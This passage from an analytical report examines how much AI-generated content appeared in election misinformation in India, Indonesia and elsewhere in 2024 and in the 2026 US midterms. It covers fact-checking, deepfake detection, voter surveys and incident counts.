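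Group members corrected at most one false message in each country. In the model of coverage, delay and effect, India's coverage is 38% if it includes every message for which a fact-check existed, but less than 1% if it includes only corrections the group could see. Checking the remaining 62% faster would have made almost no difference in these chats unless somebody also delivered the results. Garimella and colleagues think fact-checks are failing to reach the groups, rather than reaching people who forward the falsehood anyway. That seems likely given how rarely anyone posted a correction, but the data can't show what members had read elsewhere.

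### How India's fact-checkers responded

In March 2024, less than a month before voting began, the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian group, opened a WhatsApp tipline for suspected deepfakes. Its Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts audio and video but not still images. Raina, the unit's head, describes the procedure in *Year of elections*. A bot takes in each file and a person reviews it. If the reviewer suspects AI, the unit runs several detectors. When at least three indicate AI, outside forensic experts examine the file, and the unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file. The unit determines only whether a file is synthetic. Its 12 partner media organisations check whether the claim is true, and the unit includes their fact-checks in its replies.

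Requiring three detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the unit ran exactly three, each catching 90% of fakes and wrongly flagging 5% of genuine clips, like the detector in the example of a million clips. If their errors were independent, all three would flag 73% of the fakes and only about one genuine clip in 8,000. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so more genuine clips than this would reach the experts, who could still clear them.

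The rule works less well for audio, which matters because many of the clips the unit received during the election combined real footage with a cloned voice. Raina says detectors have trouble with AI-generated speech mixed with music or background noise. If each of the three caught 60% of such clips, they would all agree on 22%. Running more detectors or sending uncertain files to the experts would help.

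Raina puts the unit's caseload at hundreds of unique files, most of them videos. Most of what people sent in was the result of simple editing, BusinessWorld reports. Experts can examine hundreds of suspicious files individually, but probably not tens of thousands. The unit also reported misuse of ElevenLabs' voice-cloning tools to the company, which banned a series of users. A ban can prevent later fakes unless the user moves to another tool.

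A larger project, the Shakti collective, tried to distribute fact-checks better. More than 50 Indian fact-checking organisations and newsrooms took part, with support from Google, according to GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India’s National Elections*. Over 260 fact-checkers, reporters and editors worked together daily for three months, and publishers reissued the checks in regional languages. Only 2% of the stories the collective reviewed concerned deepfakes or other AI content, Gupta and Mathews report. Syed Nazakat, whose organisation led the project, writes that it protected millions of voters, but he does not say how many people read the checks or changed their minds.

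Platforms often failed to use the verdicts that fact-checkers gave them. In a story carried by BusinessWorld, Thomson Reuters Foundation reporters found many debunked videos on Facebook with the wrong label or no label. X had opened Community Notes to Indian contributors in April, but Karen Rebelo of BOOM said many notes stayed hidden because contributors disagreed. One misleading clip of the president of the opposition Congress party had 43,000 views and no note, even though fact-checking websites had debunked it.

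### Indonesia's hoax records

Indonesia voted on 14 February 2024. Mafindo, an Indonesian anti-hoax organisation, counted 1,292 political hoaxes in 2023, compared with 644 in 2019, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections*. The previous presidential election was in April 2019, so a fairer comparison for 2023 is 2018, which was also the year before an election. Totals in *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election* (Fajriansyah, 2024) imply about 490 political hoaxes in 2018, which makes the increase larger.

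But fact-checking grew at the same time. CekFakta, a coalition that Mafindo runs with two press organisations, debunked about 1,000 items in 2019 and 3,523 in 2023. Organisations that check more will find more, so we can't tell from these records how much of the increase came from a rise in the number of hoaxes. Mafindo's chair, Septiaji Eko Nugroho, said that the hoaxes of 2019 had done more to divide Indonesian society, although there were fewer of them.

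Neither organisation's totals separate AI items, so there is no figure to compare with BOOM's 12. Septiaji said that AI-altered audio was among the hardest material to check, because detection technology gave only about 70% confidence. An election desk would need better evidence before publicly calling a recording fake.

*CekFakta.com Coalition Records 56 Hoaxes During Election Day* (Pribadi, 2024) reports that 131 local and national media outlets looked for hoaxes from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. on Indonesia's voting day, recording 56 hoaxes and publishing 107 articles. That is almost two articles per hoax and less than one per outlet, so the number of journalists was probably not the main constraint that day. Finding reliable evidence was harder. Many Indonesians were accusing the authorities of helping one side, so fact-checkers could not settle a claim just by quoting an official and had to verify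 more on the ground. An AI system that searches official websites would face the same problem.

Capacity was a greater worry over the longer campaign. Septiaji estimated that fact-checkers could complete 400 to 500 checks a month, while a single YouTube or TikTok account could publish four or five misleading videos a day. Twenty such accounts would produce 2,400 to 3,000 videos a month, but many would repeat the same few claims. Mafindo recorded only 347 separate hoaxes in January 2024, the last full month before the vote. Matching repeated claims and ranking them by audience size could therefore have made the work manageable, at least for hoaxes on public platforms.

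### Campaigning with open fakes

Both countries had far more political AI content than fact-checkers counted, because much of it was openly artificial. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) calls deepfakes a cornerstone of the Indian elections. Indian parties made videos in which dead leaders endorsed current candidates. In Rajasthan, BJP volunteers received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader seemed to greet each of them by name. When an AI video of Modi dancing went viral, Modi joked about it.

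In Indonesia, a deepfake video showed Suharto, the former president who died in 2008, urging citizens to support the Golkar party. Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics associate with human rights abuses, appeared in AI-generated cartoons as a cuddly figure with chubby cheeks. Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the cartoons as an attempt to repair his image. Supporters could also use a campaign website to generate pictures of themselves with the candidates, but they first had to provide personal information.

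A true-or-false verdict doesn't help much here. A fact-checker can point out that Suharto is dead, but most viewers already know that, and a cartoon contains no claim to check. Fact-checkers could instead publish evidence about Prabowo's record, which the cartoons may have made voters less likely to think about. An AI label would have little effect on people who can already see the picture is artificial. Whether any of this is a problem is partly a political judgement, since campaigns have always tried to make candidates likeable. Prabowo won by a landslide, but there is no good estimate of how much the cartoons contributed.

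### What Indonesian voters believed

The best evidence on how voters responded to deepfakes comes from Muhtadi and Wihardja's *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (2024). Their institute, ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, worked with an Indonesian polling organisation to interview 2,020 eligible voters face to face in 34 provinces. There were two rounds of interviews, in November 2023 and between 2 and 9 February 2024, and 1,919 people took part in both.

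In the second interview, everyone watched two deepfakes that had gone viral. In one, the party leader Surya Paloh seemed to scold Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate his party supported. In the other, Prabowo seemed to give a speech in Arabic, which might appeal to Muslim voters. The interviewers then asked whether people had seen each video before and whether they thought the event had really happened.

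| Deepfake | Had seen it before | Thought it happened | Doubted it | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

All these percentages are shares of everyone interviewed, including people who first saw the videos during the survey, so the 28.2% for the Arabic video doesn't measure how many voters it fooled during the campaign. If people who had already seen the video were as likely to believe it as those who hadn't, about 5% of voters had both seen and believed it. The equivalent figure for the Paloh video is 4%. These are rough estimates, because earlier viewers might have been easier to fool or might have already read a correction.

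Fulcrum reports that 14.5% of respondents thought the Suharto speech was authentic. This again appears to be a percentage of everyone interviewed, since the article says that interviewers showed the deepfakes to all respondents. The video was probably not meant to deceive anyone and was obviously artificial to most viewers, but some evidently still took it as real. A clear label could help them.

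Fulcrum also concludes that 60% to 75% of respondents could identify deepfakes. That is too generous, because answering "doubtful" is different from recognising AI. The interviewers did not show a comparable genuine video, so some of these people may distrust political clips in general, and anyone who doubted every clip would have scored perfectly.

In November, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Muhtadi and Wihardja tested whether these political preferences predicted belief in February, after adjusting for age, gender, income, education and religion. People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe the Paloh video. People who leaned towards Anies or the third candidate, Ganjar Pranowo, also seemed less likely to believe the Arabic speech, but that result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Leaning towards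 Prabowo made no clear difference.

Muhtadi and Wihardja argue that the deepfakes could not have shaped respondents' preferences because the survey measured those preferences first. This holds for the Paloh video, which their sources date to January, but the argument is weaker for the Arabic speech. They cite a government notice that debunked it on 9 November 2023, eight days before the first interviews began, so some respondents could have seen the video before they rated the candidates. The notice also shows how little a published correction can achieve by itself, since three months later more than a quarter of the people who watched the video still thought the speech was real.

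Ordinary political claims reached more people than either deepfake. For example, 48% of respondents had heard that nepotism influenced a court ruling that let the president's son run for vice-president, and 31% believed it. Muhtadi and Wihardja do not class this claim as false, so these figures don't measure the spread of misinformation. They found that political preference predicted belief in such claims more clearly than it predicted belief in the deepfakes.

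### What kept deceptive AI rare

Fact-checking probably doesn't explain why deceptive AI fakes were rare. India had 17 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, more than any other country, yet old footage still spread widely there. If fact-checkers had deterred people from posting AI fakes, they should also have deterred cheapfakes like this, which are usually easier to expose.

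A better explanation is that political campaigns had little need for deceptive AI. Pratik Sinha of the Indian fact-checking website Alt News told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that people recognise a dead leader resurrected with AI as propaganda but are more likely to believe a real clip with a false label. Garimella adds that the BJP already had a large network for making and distributing WhatsApp content, so cheaper production gave it little advantage. It may give more of an advantage to a new party or a foreign propagandist without such a network.

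Language barriers and some specialists' refusal to make fakes also limited deepfakes in India. Vatsa said that making good deepfakes in Hindi and other Indian languages took money and specialist teams that few people had. Gupta and Mathews report that one AI expert turned down politicians who wanted fake recordings of their opponents, or poor fakes of their own candidates that would help them dismiss genuine footage as AI. Neither limit is likely to last, because tools for generating speech and video have improved greatly since 2024 and campaigns that can make their own fakes don't need a specialist's help.

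Closed messaging makes all of these conclusions less certain. WhatsApp accounted for only 1.5% of the political hoaxes that Mafindo found in 2023, compared with 44.6% for YouTube, but Mafindo can search YouTube and not private chats. The donated messages partly fill this gap for India. A fake that spread widely there would probably have appeared among the viral messages, but the donors, the fact-checkers and the tipline could all have missed one that circulated in small family groups the night before a vote.

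There are few comparable figures for later Indian elections. BOOM published 40 fact-checks on the four state elections of late 2024 but did not say how many involved AI. Indiastat describes the state elections of April and May 2026 as the first test of India's new rules on AI content. Sorting fact-checks from those elections into BOOM's 2024 categories would be a simple way to check whether the AI share has risen above 5% as AI tools have improved.

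## Counts of AI content across elections, 2024 to 2026

AI fakes were also a small share of the misinformation recorded in several other countries that voted in 2024. Researchers and journalists who listed political uses of AI worldwide counted between 78 and 215, a low number for a year when about half the world's population could vote. But the lists use different rules for what to count, and American campaigns used far more AI content in the 2026 midterms than in 2024.

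### Three lists of incidents

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan sorted all 78 cases in WIRED's database by intent. They counted fabricated candidate statements as deceptive, but not parody, open use of AI by campaigns or unintended chatbot errors. Thirty-nine cases had no deceptive intent. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, leaving 35 deceptive political cases worldwide. Some non-deceptive uses were clearly beneficial. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters so they could report news the government disliked without risking reprisals.

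A second list, the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, tracks significant deepfakes and other uses of generative AI from 1 September 2023, so it includes Slovakia's election. It had 133 entries when Kapoor and Narayanan compared it with WIRED's list.

The largest list comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (IPIE, 2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and records 215 incidents across 80% of them, or just over five per affected country. According to an IPIE press release (2025), the panel worked from media reports and tried to include every reported political use of AI, honest or not.

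The panel classed 69% of its incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of theirs. These results are compatible because AI content can do harm without being intended to deceive, as when an openly artificial video humiliates a candidate or a chatbot gives the wrong polling date. The panel also relied on how media reports portrayed each incident, and journalists are more likely to write about a scandal than about a well-translated speech.

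None of these totals is a count of misinformation. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined two trackers of the 2024 elections and found uses of AI that ranged from informing voters and expressing dissent to defaming opponents.

### AI's share of checked misinformation

Other organisations have published AI's share of the misinformation they recorded. The best-known figure comes from *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), written by Meta's president of global affairs. In 11 major elections, including those in Bangladesh and the United States, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms.

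This figure probably understates AI's share of political misinformation. The AI items had to concern politics or social topics, but the total seems to include misinformation on every subject. For example, if a fifth of the total was political and political AI items made up 0.9% of the total, AI's share of political misinformation would be 4.5%, close to what Indian fact-checkers found. Meta did not publish the underlying numbers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual share.

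The table lists Meta's figure alongside others from 2024. *Don't Panic Yet* collects the figures for Bangladesh, the United States and Logically Facts' total output.

| Election | Who counted | Basis | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Researchers | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| India, 2024 | BOOM | 258 election fact-checks | 5% |
| India, 2024 | Logically Facts | 224 election fact-checks | 4% |
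| United States, 2024 | News Literacy Project | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| 11 major elections, 2024 | Meta | All fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | Under 1% |
| Not limited to one election, 2024 | Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheapfakes outnumbered AI items by seven to one in the News Literacy Project's US records and by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh. That puts cheapfakes at roughly 40% of the examples in both countries. Most of the rest presumably involved no altered media, since a false sentence is enough to start a rumour.

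Only counts, not percentages, are available for Britain and the EU. Britain's Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. By design, these counts exclude content that did not go viral.

### What the counts leave out

Counts include only the AI content that somebody has recognised. Campaigns often have no incentive to reveal their use of AI, as the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) notes of its own count for six countries. Researchers mostly cannot see private messages, except through rare projects such as the one in India that collected donated WhatsApp messages.

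Text is probably the largest gap in these counts, because an AI-written post looks like any other post, whereas a cloned voice can sound wrong. DC Weekly published AI-rewritten articles for months, but the whole operation would be one entry in a list of incidents, the same as a single joke video.

Lists based on media reports also overrepresent countries that have many reporters and whose languages the compilers can read. The panel found no incidents in a fifth of its countries. Some of those countries may have had no AI content, but others may have had some that nobody reported.

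Shares of fact-checks have a different problem. They can stay the same while the number of AI fakes grows, because the number of fact-checks depends on staff. Suppose a team checks 100 of the 1,000 false posts in one campaign, and 5% of the false posts are AI fakes. At the next election there are 10,000 false posts, still 5% AI fakes, and the team again checks 100. It finds about five AI fakes both times, although the real number has risen from 50 to 500.

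### A small share of a large total

Even 1% of fact-checked content can be a large number of pieces. Meta's platforms showed fact-checking labels on 49 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025. If AI content had made up 1% of them, that would be 490,000 pieces, though many would be copies of the same few fakes.

The effect on voters also depends on who sees the content. Suppose people in a country with 50 million voters see false political claims 2 billion times during a campaign, and 1% of these views, or 20 million, are of AI fakes. Spread evenly, that is 0.4 views per voter over the campaign, which would hardly matter. If someone aimed them all at 500,000 voters in a few close districts, each would see 40, even though AI fakes would still make up 1% of the national total.

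### Demand, attention and cheap substitutes

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the supply of fakes was never the main constraint. For each deceptive case in WIRED's database, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall, which played one fixed message. Donald Trump shared fake images of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but his campaign could have got similar pictures by giving away shirts at a rally. Two other images he shared were genuine photographs of one such fan.

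The second part of the argument is about demand. *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites research in which people with unfavourable views of vaccines were much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. On this view, people look for claims that fit what they already believe, and the internet has long had more than enough such claims. Extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same committed readers, and better fakes add little because an old photograph with a new caption is good enough for someone who wants to believe it.

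This seems right for most partisan misinformation, and it explains why cheapfakes remained so common in 2024. It applies less well to false information about how to vote, such as a notice giving the wrong closing time for a polling station. Voters have no political reason to want such a notice to be true. They believe it because it looks ordinary and they have no reason to doubt it. Kapoor and Narayanan also say their claim may apply best to polarised, close races in which the leading parties are about equally able to reach voters.

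The cost comparison also covers only one fake. A thousand different fakes would cost $300,000 without AI, at $300 each, but $1,000 at the $1 that the audio for the Biden robocall reportedly cost. Few propagandists could find an audience for a thousand fakes, but they could test many versions and promote the few that worked.

Simon and Altay acknowledge that propagandists may replace some crude fakes with AI ones now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make. If so, the AI share of misinformation could rise from 5% to 50% without any increase in the total. A higher share in later elections would therefore refute their argument only if the total, or its audience, also grew.

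### Why some creators avoid hidden fakes

Daepp and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on interviews with 72 people. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who counter manipulation. In India, just after the national vote, they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make content.

They sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile. Hidden, hostile fakes, the kind fact-checkers had most expected, were uncommon. Indian creators more often made candidates sing, gave them heroic muscles or put opponents' faces into Bollywood scenes. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making an image deliberately cartoonish so viewers would know it was AI. It still conveyed its message because supporters did not care whether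 it was real.

Fear of the law was one reason to make AI use obvious. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, temporarily stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of a Bollywood actress caused a national outcry, and he later added visible watermarks to his work. Another reason was to protect one's reputation. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing business on a successful Instagram page, said clients would stop hiring him if they caught him doing something shady.

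These accounts are believable, but they come from people who agreed to talk to researchers, some of them under their own names. Someone who makes illegal fakes would be much less likely to volunteer. The study is good evidence of what restrains known creators, but it gives little indication of how many others there are.

Daepp and colleagues say that these limits hardly affect foreign governments, anonymous troll groups or disposable accounts. In IPIE's count, 46% of incidents had no known source and foreign actors produced 20%. So up to two-thirds of the reported incidents may have come from people with little to fear from local courts or lost clients. Known parties and candidates produced 25%. But journalists may overlook routine campaign use, so the true share from parties is probably higher.

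AI also helps anonymous operators hide coordination by rewording the same message, a benefit that the cost of a single fake does not capture. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same caption, so using ChatGPT to vary the captions helps hide a paid campaign. In Taiwan, a burst of reworded posts followed a mistranslated government alert that reported a missile instead of a satellite. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in reworded posts than in identical copies. Claim matching can group the posts, but it can't show that forty apparent citizens are one operation, and that disguise may mislead people more than the claim itself.

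### Weaker tools, missed fakes and other harms

One reply to the sceptics is that the tools of 2024 were not good enough. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that earlier synthetic media often had visible flaws, whereas videos from OpenAI's Sora can look extremely real. The Munich Security Conference expects the risks to grow as AI becomes more persuasive and people pay less attention to political information. Better tools would matter most where poor quality was the obstacle, as with deepfakes in Indian languages, and less for people who can already mislead voters with old footage.

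Another objection is that the counts leave out AI content that researchers can't detect. Simon and Altay answer that if AI content had swayed voters on a large scale, there would probably have been gaps between polls and results, or odd turnout figures. That is reasonable for a swing of ten points, but polls are often wrong by two or three points, so a shift of half a point, or a larger one in a single district, would go unnoticed. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

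The third reply is that AI content can do harm without changing who wins. IFES's *Brave New Ballot*, from an organisation that supports election authorities, makes this argument and also expects the volume of synthetic media to grow. A study described in Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* found no conclusive evidence that AI had directly altered a major election in 2024, but warned that it could erode trust in information generally. Three kinds of harm need separate answers:

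- **Doubt.** Trump falsely said that a montage of his own gaffes was AI-generated, Poynter reported. Simon and Altay reply that politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence and that AI adds only a marginal advantage. The older experiments on the liar's dividend partly support them, since denials did little against video.
- **Harassment.** Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave sexual images made without consent out of their argument. A fact-check can establish that such an image is fake, but it does not undo the humiliation, and it may bring the image more attention.
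- **Targeting.** Simon and Altay cite experiments in which GPT-4's personalised political messages persuaded people no better than its generic ones. Newer models might do better. But a false notice about a polling place only has to reach the right neighbourhood, so it needs no personalised persuasion.

### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

The 2026 midterms are the best test so far of whether 2024's low numbers would last. Deck (2026), summarising Poynter's finding for Nieman Lab, reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times what they had spent in the 2024 cycle. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

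The ratio is large mainly because the 2024 figure was very small. Dividing $187 million by 3,000 gives about $62,000 for 2024, in a cycle that cost more than $15 billion overall. If the 2024 count had missed $1 million of AI ads, the true ratio would be about 180. That is still a large increase, so spending on AI ads clearly rose.

AI ads were still a minority of political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* put total ad spending near $2 billion by late May, more than five months before the vote. The final total must have been much higher, so the AI share was probably well below 9%, though the AI spending figure and this total may not cover exactly the same races.

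Much of the spending on AI-generated political ads came late in the campaign. In early October, the Wesleyan project had counted almost 170 ads and $80 million in spending (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Ten days later, its count had reached 220 ads and $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Part of the increase may reflect better tracking, but the rest came when fact-checkers had only a few weeks left before the election.

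*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026) reported that more than 70% of these AI videos did not disclose their use of AI. Franz and Ridout blame a patchwork of state laws. Not all of the undisclosed ads were deceptive, because a cartoon needs no label and some ads used AI for only part of the picture. But *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) reported that attack ads showing candidates in compromising, invented situations had become common by June.

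These results support the prediction that AI content would grow, but they also fit the argument about attention. Campaigns spent the $187 million on showing the ads, an average of about $620,000 per ad by mid-October. That is far more than it costs to generate a short video.

In the midterms, identifiable groups paid for fake scenes of their opponents, which makes it hard to claim that reputation generally restrains known creators. Obvious exaggeration may have protected these groups, as it protected the Indian creators, but Tuquero found that such ads also distorted what James Talarico had said and believed. Viewers who already dislike a candidate may not mind that the picture is fake if they think the quotation is true.

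Nobody has shown that the ads worked. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in September that the ads' effect on turnout was unclear. Paid political ads generally persuade few people, and AI ones may do worse. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that AI ads can backfire.

### Other elections since 2024

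In New York's 2025 mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo's AI-generated ads about Zohran Mamdani drew widespread criticism, FiftyPlusOne reports. Mamdani won, but one race isn't enough to tell whether the ads hurt Cuomo. In California's 2026 primary, candidate Spencer Pratt became well known partly through AI videos with scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of the videos and Pratt shared them, so free AI content can reach a large audience when a prominent person shares it. Neither case involved the hidden fakes that people feared in 2024.

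Few figures exist for the AI share of fact-checks in 2025 and 2026 elections, which makes a direct comparison with 2024 difficult. Broader measures suggest an increase. In Science Feedback's European samples, roughly a fifth of misinformation posts on TikTok and YouTube contained AI images or video, far above any share in the table. But the samples cover all subjects, not just elections, and the researchers sampled posts directly instead of counting published fact-checks. TikTok and YouTube are also video platforms, where AI content is likely to be more common than on Facebook.

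A University of Girona study found malicious uses of AI in elections in almost half of the world's countries since 2023, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. This figure measures how many countries were affected, not how much content there was, since a country with one fake counts the same as a country with a thousand.

### Whether fact-checking contained AI fakes

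As in India, fact-checking was probably not the main reason deceptive AI fakes were rare in 2024, because cheapfakes got the same checks and were still several times as common. Russian operators also had alternatives to AI. Poynter reported that they used an actor for a video falsely accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

Restrictions on AI tools may have helped. Clegg wrote that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the 2024 vote. The refusals may have prevented fewer deepfakes than that, because one person can make many requests, most may have been jokes, and anyone refused could try another tool. Poynter's reporters found that Meta's AI readily produced images that could have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets.

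Experts told Poynter that new laws and public attention had also mattered. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Meta took down about 20 covert influence operations around the world in 2024, identifying them by how the accounts behaved, not by whether their posts were AI-generated. This approach can catch reworded posts that look unremarkable individually, but not a fake shared by a real politician.

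By mid-October, the Wesleyan project had found 220 AI ads in the midterms, or between five and six a week since January. American fact-checkers could have covered that many between them. But a published check does not remove an ad, so a sponsor with money could keep showing it after fact-checkers had explained what was wrong with it.
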